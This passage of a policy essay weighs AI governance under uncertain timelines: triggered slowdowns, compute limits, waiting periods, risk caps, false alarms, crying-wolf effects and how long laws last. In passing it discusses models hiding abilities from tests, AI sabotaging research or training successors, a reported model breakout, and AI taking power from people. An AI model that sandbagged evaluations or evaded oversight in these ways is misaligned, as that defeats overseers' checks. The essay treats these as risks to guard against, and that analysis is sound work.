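Delegation lets an agency change the rules itself. Bullock considers this the main advantage of federal law over state law. He notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a fuller one. He also doubts that New York's office, part of a state financial regulator, could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. The FRONTIER Act also delegates. Verifiers must explain how their methods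 will keep pace with the technology, and they lose their licenses if the technology makes those methods obsolete.

An agency with the power to strengthen rules can also neglect them. Bullock points out that the current Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety, but Bullock still thinks the legal powers would be worth having in case officials change their minds. Khan adds that whoever revises the rules will be open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. American law limits this somewhat by requiring agencies to consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule, though this makes changes somewhat slower. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies stretch their powers, so Congress has to write the authority into the law if it wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower a threshold in 2034.

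LawAI recommends that legislators state a law's purpose, schedule reviews, and name an agency with the information and expertise to update it. The EU comes fairly close to this for its computation threshold. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, though the Parliament or the member states can veto the change. The Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them objects, so the threshold can still change in the late 2030s even if the EU hasn't passed another AI law.

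## Designing a slowdown that starts at a capability milestone

A slightly wrong threshold in a disclosure law may lead a company to file an unnecessary report, but a wrong threshold for a slowdown may make a whole industry stop training models for no reason, or let it continue when it should have stopped. In the earlier worked example, which used invented percentages, a triggered slowdown was a good choice when the trigger had a 70% chance of working, and no better than a testing office at 60%. The real chance would depend on how well legislators designed the trigger and whether officials acted on it.

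### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a capability, such as being able to do all of a company's programming, and a measurement that shows whether AI has it. Someone needs the authority to declare that it does. The policy must also specify what companies must then do or stop doing, and a date or condition that ends the restrictions.

Most of the public argument is about the response, but the other parts affect whether the response ever happens. An official will be reluctant to declare a milestone met if doing so will cost large companies billions of dollars, and even more reluctant if nobody has settled how the restrictions end. A long wait makes this harder, because by 2036 the tests may be out of date and the official may be someone who never believed in the danger.

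### Promises that companies made in advance

AI companies began publishing triggers of their own in 2023. Each company named abilities that would make a model too dangerous for its existing protections and explained what it would do if a model came close to having them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that companies promised to guard model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves and to add safeguards against misuse. They also set conditions for halting development if these measures weren't enough. But each company chose its own tests, ran them, judged the results and decided what to do next.

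In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, less than three years after it published its first policy of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." A company gives up little when it promises to pause. By the time a model nears the threshold, stopping may mean losing customers and falling behind rivals, and the company is free to rewrite the promise.

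The if-then idea persisted in another form. In June, Anthropic asked AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

Anthropic has also slowed down without a binding promise. In November it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says no safety incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. Anthropic says the delay helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentary on the announcement, reports that Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments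 and not permanent commitments.

So outsiders can't rely on companies to carry out a plan that may not be needed until 2036, since a company may break a promise to slow down or slow down without having promised to. A law would bind a company's American rivals too, which would remove one of the strongest reasons for breaking a promise. Congress could repeal the law, but not as quietly as a company can edit its own policy.

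### Why start at the Automated Coder?

The AI Futures Project would begin an aggressive slowdown at roughly its Automated Coder milestone. AI that good at programming could greatly speed up AI research, so the danger might grow quickly afterward, when extra time for safety research would be most useful.

The project assumes, for illustration, that AI developing at full speed would take a year and a half to get from this milestone to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task. A slowdown that began on time could therefore still lengthen that period.

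The definition should also remain useful because it depends on whether a company would sooner give up its programmers or its coding AI. That choice will still mean much the same thing in 2036, whereas a benchmark that is hard in 2026 will probably be useless by then.

No company will ever face that choice, so somebody has to guess what it would choose. Executives would have a good reason to say they still needed their programmers if the other answer meant losing most of their research computing. Auditors could instead look at behavior, such as how much code people still check and how far a team falls behind when it works without AI for a week. Sarma and colleagues want companies to track what fraction of code changes and experiments AI agents complete, but add that each company may be reluctant to share such figures unless its competitors do too.

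Coding is also only part of AI research. IFP distinguishes software engineering from research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth trying, and finds clearer evidence of rapid improvement in engineering. If AI took over coding in 2029 but still had poor research taste in 2035, a slowdown that began at the Automated Coder milestone might start years too early.

### Four ways to slow down

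In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described four options for slowing American AI companies, and suggested starting with the simplest and moving to better ones as the government learned to run them. The simplest, which the project sees as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. Companies would still earn money but couldn't train anything. But they could prepare training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

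A longer-lasting option would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, since most projects are a bit of both, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

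If the publication rules required too much openness, a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it. Officials would adjust the rules until they worked and then raise the share.

Requirements set as percentages also become looser as computing power grows. The project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power, for an effective total of 10%. If a company's computing power doubled every year, that 10% would equal all its initial computing power after about 3.3 years. The minimums would suit the year or so that the project thinks America could slow down alone, but not a decade-long slowdown.

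Instead of the minimum shares of computing power, the project could choose a rule that companies must wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it in their research. This would delay when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, reversing the usual order.

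The project's ideal policy is a direct cap on risk. Several outside organizations, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to disaster. The government would average these estimates and require each company to keep its average below a limit. A company could comply by using a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved, without slowing everything down.

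The project's example limits each of three companies to about a 1% monthly risk of an outcome as grave as AI permanently taking power from people. The project acknowledges that this is enormous by the standards of aviation, where the US regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If all three companies ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. A risk cap should therefore also limit the total, or the monthly limit should fall as the slowdown gets longer.

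The risk cap would also depend heavily on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares of computing are cruder but harder to abuse, because every leading company faces the same percentages. A late arrival of AGI would help the risk cap most, since assessors would have years to practice before anything serious depended on their estimates.

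### The July letter, IFP and Amodei

The project wrote its options in response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter in which AI company employees asked for an international effort to develop pacing tools. According to IFP, the letter rests on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks. IFP found that the letter gave no specific justification for any of the three claims.

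The letter doesn't specify a response, which probably helped it attract signatories who want different things. Dean Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. That would restrict companies far less than making them stop training altogether.

IFP turns the request into an if-then rule, under which companies would move resources out of automated research only if that research crossed a threshold of severe risk. CAISI would write guidelines in advance on the thresholds, how closely people must supervise automated research, and how to move staff and computing power without ruining the companies. Crossing a threshold would only prompt the government to consider acting. IFP doesn't think the current level of automation justifies a slowdown, and it values the guidelines mainly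 as a planning exercise for a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

IFP also suggests that specific thresholds could help people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who thinks AI research will never speed up much gives up little by agreeing to restrictions that apply only if it does. This is one of the best arguments for a capability trigger when nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but it works only if skeptics trust how the threshold is measured.

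Amodei's plan focuses more narrowly on AI that improves AI. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called a pause infeasible and undesirable but outlined a law that would include speed limits. Parekh explains that a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The law would also block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if safety and security hadn't improved to match.

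Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic's wait may be shorter because a company acting alone can give up only a little time. Amodei notes that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The waiting period and the nine-month rule both keep the newest AI out of research for a fixed time. How much they slow research depends on how fast AI is improving. IFP says the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. The table shows how many times longer the newest model's tasks could be than those of the model researchers were allowed to use, at that rate and at a hypothetical rate of one doubling a month.

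| Wait before researchers can use a model | Task length doubles every 7 months | Task length doubles every month |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 1.05 times | 1.4 times |
| 60 days | 1.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 90 days | 1.3 times | 7.8 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 512 times |

Waiting periods have little effect when progress is slow and a large effect when it is explosive, so they partly act as a trigger without anyone having to declare a milestone. A government unsure when AGI will arrive could adopt a 60-day wait now and keep it for 15 years with modest drawbacks. Adopting the nine-month rule early would have greater drawbacks, because researchers would be using noticeably weaker tools every year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have little effect even in the faster case, though Amodei argues that any delay at least stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

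Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts slowdown proposals into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on speed. Leicht would prepare all three and use them in sequence. Leicht warns that if politicians become frightened before anyone has a workable design, they will do something blunt, such as shutting down a lab or two. That could happen well before AGI, so the design work is useful even if AGI is far away.

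### False alarms add up

Suppose a government tests for the milestone once a month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when AI hasn't reached it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 71% after two years (24 tests) and 99.8% after ten years (120 tests), with about six false alarms expected over the ten years.

A test that is acceptable to someone who expects AGI in 2028 is therefore nearly useless to someone planning for 2036. One remedy is to start the slowdown only when two independent tests both indicate that the milestone has been reached. Both will indicate this by mistake 0.25% of the time. If each test has a 90% chance of detecting the real milestone, both will detect it 81% of the time.

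| | One positive test is enough | Two must agree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a false alarm within 2 years | 71% | 6% |
| Chance of a false alarm within 10 years | 99.8% | 26% |
| Expected false alarms in 10 years | 6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of detecting the real milestone in a given month | 90% | 81% |

The lower detection rate does limited harm because the government tests again the next month. If errors are independent from month to month, the average delay from missed detections rises only from about three days to about seven.

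False alarms can do far more harm than that. In the earlier worked example, each year of slowdown caused a loss of 20, so a false alarm that stopped work for three months would cause a loss of 5. Six false alarms would cause a loss of 30, reducing the triggered slowdown's value from 20 to −10 if AGI came in ten years. Requiring two tests to agree would reduce the expected loss from false alarms to 1.5. Even if that also reduced the chance of the trigger working from 70% to 63%, the slowdown would be worth 11.5.

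These results assume that the two tests err independently, which is hard to achieve. The tests might use similar questions or share a wrong assumption about which skills matter. If half the false alarms in one test also appeared in the other, the ten-year chance of a joint false alarm would be 95% instead of 26%. A model that hid its abilities might also get past both tests every month. The second test should be of a different kind, such as an audit of how a company's researchers spend their time.

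Beginning with a weaker response would also make false alarms less disruptive. One positive test could bring in extra auditors and require weekly reports, while training could be restricted only if both tests were positive. Six false alarms in a decade would then mean six months of extra work for the auditors.

### Arguments about whether the milestone has arrived

Sarma and colleagues are wary of using capability milestones as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

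The history of past milestones is weaker evidence against a trigger written into law, because no law required anything to happen when AI passed the bar exam. But it does suggest that governments shouldn't count on an impressive result alone to create agreement. The false-alarm arithmetic shows that a trigger may go off too often, and the history suggests that officials may not respond when it goes off for good reason. Requiring more confirmation reduces false alarms but gives people who don't want to act another result to dispute.

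Experts already disagree about whether AI is speeding up its own development. In August 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its recent models were improving faster than earlier ones, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported. A law that required a slowdown once AI doubled the pace of progress would have started an argument over which measurement counted.

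Sarma and colleagues prefer milestones that trigger a reassessment. Planners would revisit any policy that assumed AGI would arrive late if, for example, AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself or more than half of AI research became substantially automated. This is safer than an automatic slowdown if AGI is far away, since a mistaken reassessment wastes only the time spent in meetings. It is riskier if AI is about to improve very quickly.

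A compromise would make a light response automatic and a heavier one the default. Once both tests were positive, the heavier restrictions would begin after 30 days unless a named official published reasons for stopping them, so the official could no longer block a slowdown by doing nothing.

### Gaming the test and recognizing the milestone too late

A company that wanted to avoid restrictions could train its models to do badly on tests of AI research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. They could give a model extra training on research tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and use other AI systems to search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Some tests should also be private so that companies can't prepare for them.

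Companies could use other tricks to get around limits on computing power. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data and count the work as serving a customer, or train its next model on records of what real customers did. The project would ban both and rely on auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties to enforce the ban. Leicht still considers limits on inputs fairly easy to game.

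A company could also avoid a waiting period that covers only "significantly" more capable models by making ten small updates, none of them significant on its own. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed its wait, so that the small gains add up.

Even honest companies and officials may recognize the milestone late. If AI takes 18 months to go from the Automated Coder to outperforming top experts, and officials take six months to agree that it has reached the first milestone, they lose a third of that time. Waiting for quarterly reports would use up more of it before officials began their debate. AI would also keep improving while they debated, so the slowdown would begin with more dangerous systems than its designers had in mind.

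A government in that position might not have time to set up publication rules or train risk assessors. It would probably have to start with the temporary pause, the simplest of the four options, and work out the rest while AI training was stopped.

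## Whether early warnings that fail damage later ones

A slowdown that waits for a milestone depends on officials who still take the danger seriously when AI gets there. Forecasters who warned too early may have made such officials harder to find. The crying-wolf argument against short-timeline advocacy has four steps:

1. Someone warns that AI will become dangerous by a particular date.
2. The date passes without a disaster.
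3. Listeners lose trust in the speaker, and in anyone who sounded similar.
4. When a later warning is true, they ignore it.

If AGI arrives late, the early warnings will look foolish while the danger still lies ahead. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, fears that by 2035 the people working on catastrophic AI risks may have lost much of their influence, because so many years will have passed without the changes they talked about. In 2023, when many leading researchers and executives were warning about extinction, some people in AI safety also worried that the warnings had caught on too soon.

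Others replied that AI would keep doing new and impressive things, so nobody in 2033 would remember 2023 as a fuss about nothing. But ten years of useful assistants and better medicine could also make AI look harmless and persuade people that the warnings were silly, even if everyone agreed that the technology mattered.

### Did anyone believe the date?

A failed AGI forecast can disappoint only people who believed it. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that many survey respondents in Sweden expected human-level AI to be more than 20 years away. If 2027 is uneventful, they may instead feel vindicated, which could make them harder to persuade with later warnings.

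Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether people worry more when AI is forecast to replace workers sooner. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read nothing about dates. Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

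UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs or increase support for any of the policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a date were modestly more worried about unemployment than the control group, but 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable.

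The experiment could have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is nearly 6 percentage points. Menon and Zhang tested only a single short text about jobs on ordinary citizens, and a senator who has had an hour's briefing about losing control of AI might react differently. Because they questioned people only once, they couldn't measure what happens to trust after a predicted date passes.

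The result weakens the usual reason for naming an early year, which is that urgency wins support. If a forecast of 2030 wins no more support than one of 2060, a forecaster gains little by risking their reputation on the earlier date.

### The attack that came before the date

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people were disappointed with it. Within days David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong."

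Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the whole statement. Sacks reasoned that if AI were about to improve itself explosively, one model would leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, five American companies kept overtaking one another, and their models were becoming more specialized. He called both AGI and predictions of mass job loss overhyped, but acknowledged that the race could change and a few companies might still dominate the market. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong."

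But none of the best-known dates had passed. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 19 months after Sacks's statement, and explosive improvement comes later. A close race in 2025 was hardly evidence against a takeoff in 2027. The two officials discounted the warning before anyone could know whether it was false. A vaguer date probably wouldn't have helped much, because Sacks was complaining about how AI was developing at least as much as about when AGI would come.

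Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) and Fortune (2025) both covered the statement within two days. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that conversations about preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent as a result. It partly blamed OpenAI, which could have saved the name GPT-5 for a bigger advance. OpenAI's choice of name may therefore have hurt the case for preparing more than any missed forecast had.

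The people under attack mostly held firm. MIT Technology Review interviewed several of them for a package of stories about correcting hype. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post by the journalist who did the interviews, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Kokotajlo were among those who discussed why they were still worried. The interviews show that the speakers hadn't lost confidence in themselves, but not whether policymakers had lost confidence in them.

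### From wrong dates to bad motives

By the fall of 2026, AI agents were finishing jobs that take skilled people days, so Krishnan's verdict looked premature. Sacks had been right that the leading companies would stay close together. Attacks on AI warnings continued, but most were now about motives.

In September Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that humanity might not be here in five years. David Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*) and asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, accused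 the companies of trying to create a cartel that would save them from financial ruin.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He added that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, though they might still exploit it.

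Some critics still made the crying-wolf charge directly. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complained that the industry had called AI's risks imminent five years ago, three years ago and last month, and that none had materialized. He grouped these warnings with Bill Gates's 2004 promise to get rid of spam within two years and Elon Musk's old prediction of a man on Mars. On this view, safety researchers have to answer for other people's failed predictions, including optimistic ones.

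In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists a century of failed warnings, such as the claim after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization. This record is a fair reason to distrust anyone who calls a catastrophe inevitable, but it is much weaker evidence against a 10% risk, the figure Mueller quotes for AI. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would survive to compile it.

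Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the public has not stopped listening to warnings about AI. In January the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, found that concern about AI was growing rapidly and that most people wanted robust regulation. The institute campaigns against overriding state AI laws, and it drew much of its sample from six states, but the result would be surprising if the public had stopped paying attention.

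In June, ten months after Sacks's statement, President Trump also signed the executive order on testing the most advanced models before release, and the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models over a hacking risk. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* interprets the order as recognizing that AI carries risks, but not as treating it as inherently dangerous. Officials who dismissed forecasts of AGI could still respond to a demonstrated ability. Getting them to act on a danger that nobody can demonstrate yet is harder, because they have to trust the person giving the warning.

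### False alarms in emergencies and experiments

False alarms can make people stop responding. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, in Nautilus, describes the town of Carnation, which has had so many false evacuation alarms that one resident said she would wait next time and try to find out whether the danger was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else was coming. Some studies of extreme weather also find that people who have experienced many false alarms are less likely to take shelter.

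People also ignore good warnings for other reasons. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that 40% of residents stayed when Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, despite mandatory evacuation orders and a warning of "certain death." Even a perfect record of past warnings therefore wouldn't guarantee that people obeyed the next one.

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and its false alarm rate varied between groups.

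People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high, consistent with the crying-wolf argument. They also did worse when it was very low, presumably because an adviser who avoids nearly all false alarms also fails to warn of some icy nights. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

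Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, ran a similar game with real money. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to protect themselves or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others. There were eight groups of 30 students. Some groups saw the probability of a loss in that round, some saw only a recommendation, some saw both and some neither.

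Recommendations worked better than probabilities when they told students to do what they would have done anyway, but probabilities were better at getting students to change their usual choice, which is the purpose of a warning. Recommendations to change that came without a probability suffered more from the crying-wolf effect, because they sounded certain and were sometimes wrong. Showing students both the recommendation and the probability kept most of the advantages of each.

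The game also shows why a good forecaster will sometimes give false alarms. Protection is worth buying whenever the probability of a loss is higher than the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss. If protection against a loss of 100 tokens costs 75, the probability must be above 75%. If it costs only 5, a 6% chance is enough, and 94 out of every 100 such warnings would be false alarms. People who ask only for cheap measures can therefore defend a warning that will probably come to nothing. People who want to halt AI development need to point to either a higher probability or a much larger loss, and they will face more resentment if nothing happens.

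These results apply only partly to AI. The students found out what had happened after every round, while people hearing about AGI see a predicted date missed once every few years and then argue about what it means. The experimenters were also neutral, and nobody suspected them of profiting from the warnings. Most importantly, the students saw true alarms as well as false ones. If the danger is AI taking over permanently, people will survive to judge only the alarms that were false or whose danger was averted. This probably makes the crying-wolf effect stronger for AI than it was in the lab.

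### How much a quiet year should count

Defenders of early warnings say that a forecast of a 20% chance isn't refuted when nothing happens. Ord compares such a warning to one about a volcano that experts give a 20% chance of erupting next year. A mayor who carried on as if it wouldn't erupt would be irresponsible, even if the year then passed without an eruption.

But a year without the predicted event should still lower the experts' credibility somewhat. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is right and a 50% chance that the true risk is only 2%. The table shows how confident the listener should be in the forecaster after the event doesn't happen.

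| Chance of disaster the forecaster gave | After one quiet period | After five |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 45% | 27% |
| 50% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | Almost zero |

Someone who gave a volcano a 20% chance of erupting within a year loses little credibility if that year is quiet, but can't repeat the same warning forever. If the chance really were 20% each year, the volcano would have a 67% chance of erupting at least once in five years. Someone who gave a 90% chance deserves to lose almost all credibility after the first quiet year.

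Most of the prominent AGI forecasts look more like the top row. Even Kokotajlo gives only a 28% chance of AGI during the current presidential term. Ord observes, though, that while academics may hope listeners treat a named year as a median, most treat it as the moment when they can start complaining. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many media outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a sharp prediction.

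A similar mistake happened inside the safety community. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay for readers of the LessWrong forum, proposed that if the world felt basically the same in 2028, people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The essay's point about morale is reasonable. Fear can help people act in a short emergency, but nobody can stay frightened for decades, and people who try will burn out. One commenter objected to the date, saying that most people with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so they would expect a quiet 2028.

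Listeners can do better by judging forecasters individually than by trusting or distrusting them all at once. If AGI has not arrived by 2032, they should rely less on Kokotajlo and more on Ord, whose median forecast is 2038. Ord also wants governments to prepare, so they would still be hearing that advice.

### The Y2K problem

A precaution that works can look like a false alarm. Because programmers had stored years as two digits to save space, many people feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments spent billions of dollars on repairs, and the United Nations had a center that tracked each country's progress. January 1, 2000, passed without major computer failures, and people came to cite Y2K as an example of needless panic. Strom compared AI doom to Y2K in September 2026.

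Defenders of the Y2K effort say that little went wrong when the year 2000 began because of more than a decade of work. Skeptics reply that some countries did much less and also had few serious failures. Both could be partly right, since engineers fixed real faults and some of the spending was probably unnecessary. People could at least compare results, because millions of separate computers ran either repaired or unrepaired software.

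With AI there may be no comparison group. If governments slow down every leading company and nothing goes wrong, nobody can observe what would have happened without the slowdown. The essay on chilling out in 2028 also raises the possibility that *AI 2027* might fail to come true because so many people read it. That could be correct, but forecasters could use the same excuse for any failed prediction. The essay therefore recommends working out beforehand what people would expect to see if the warning had worked and what they would expect to see if it had been wrong.

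Records of near misses would help. The July 2026 breakout of OpenAI's models is better evidence of danger than any forecast, and people can still cite it in 2036. Reports of failures that caused no harm would help later officials judge whether a precaution worked or was never needed.

Y2K warnings were easier to handle than AI warnings because everyone knew the date and programmers knew how to fix the problem.

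### The cost of saying nothing

Forecasters could protect their reputations by keeping quiet until they were sure, but Ord warns that by then only the crudest responses would still be possible.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the tradeoff. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving soon and a 70% chance of arriving late. A warning that names an early year raises the chance that governments are ready by 20 percentage points if AGI arrives soon, but lowers it by 10 points if AGI arrives late, because the speaker has lost credibility. The average effect is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1 point, slightly worse than silence. A warning that gives a range of years might raise readiness by only 15 points in the early case but lower it by only 3 in the late one, for an average effect of 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 points, better than silence.

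On these numbers, naming the year would be better than silence if early arrival were more than 33% likely, but better than giving the range only if it were more than about 58% likely. Menon and Zhang's results suggest that naming an early year may add almost no persuasion, in which case giving the range is better at any probability.

Warnings can also do harm without damaging anyone's credibility. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that people who announced that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. Investors and governments that believe a decisive technology is three years away may well decide to race for it. People who expect AGI late have reason to take this argument seriously, because the added speed could make early AGI more likely.

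### How to give a date

Ord mainly advises stating a range. He thinks a smart policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's forecast would say it amounts to having no idea when AGI will come, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. That slightly undersells the forecast, but it is closer to the truth than "four years," which most people would hear as three to five. Ord also advises more caution about making claims that will seem discredited if AGI takes a long time.

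Eli Lifland told AXRP that a vague forecast is more likely to be true than a specific one, but that working through the details gives people concrete hypotheses to examine. The *AI 2027* team could have kept the details and dropped the year from the title. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

News reports don't always preserve a forecaster's careful wording. When Kokotajlo pushed back his dates, the Irish Examiner ran the January 2026 headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which made a revised forecast sound like a postponed event. A forecaster can make this less likely by putting the probability in the same sentence as the year, so that a reporter has to cut it deliberately.

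Officials may also find a range useless without a recommendation. LeClerc quotes an Army Corps of Engineers general who asked atmospheric scientists for "less data and more decision-level information." Bolton and Katok's results suggest giving officials both a forecast and a recommendation. Using Ord's figures, an adviser might say that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years and an even chance of arriving after 2038, and that a testing office is worth funding in either case. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, nobody can fairly call that adviser wrong, and the testing office will have had five more years to practice.

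A wide range has the drawback of being hard to disprove. In 2023 Hinton predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so critics can't declare him wrong until 2043. Forecasters can address this by adding predictions that people can check sooner, such as the length of the tasks AI agents will be able to finish by the end of next year. They can also tie the warning to an ability instead of a date. "If AI can do most AI research by itself, governments will need a way to slow it down" is as useful in 2036 as in 2026, and it wouldn't become false if AI took longer than expected to gain that ability.

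## Whether safety laws outlast the forecasts used to pass them

A law can stay in force long after people stop believing the warning that led to it. Legislators can also repeal it within a few years, or leave it in place without funding or enforcing it. If AGI arrives in the late 2030s, the rules governments made in 2025 and 2026 will help only if they still work then, after several elections and perhaps ten years of public mockery of *AI 2027*.

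### On the books but not in force

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, survived more than 70 repeal attempts in Congress during its first decade. The legal scholar Scheffler (2024) recounts how some of its parts stopped working anyway. Congress created a commission on the health care workforce but never funded it. It also kept the requirement that most people have insurance but cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero.

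California's SB 53 could decay in the same way and still be counted as an AI safety law. In 2036, companies might still be publishing safety frameworks that the state has no staff to read, the attorney general might never have fined anyone, and the compute threshold might cover the wrong models.

### How long laws last

Political scientists used to think government programs almost never ended. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that even when governments closed an agency, they usually moved its programs somewhere else. But Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell later found that a spending program has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, according to Patashnik and Zelizer in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, told the Niskanen Center in an interview that a program's yearly chance of either ending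 or changing substantially is 4–5%. About 15% of programs are gone within 20 years.

At those rates, a program created in 2026 would have a 2% chance of having ended by 2028 and a 10% chance by 2036. The chance that Congress had changed or ended it would be 8–10% by 2028 and 34–40% by 2036. Outright repeal therefore looks like a smaller danger than amendment, even by 2036.

These figures may overstate how long AI safety laws would last, because spending programs have recipients who lobby to keep the money coming, and a rule that only imposes duties on companies does not. Some of the changes would be improvements, though, and an AI law that nobody had amended by 2036 would probably be useless.

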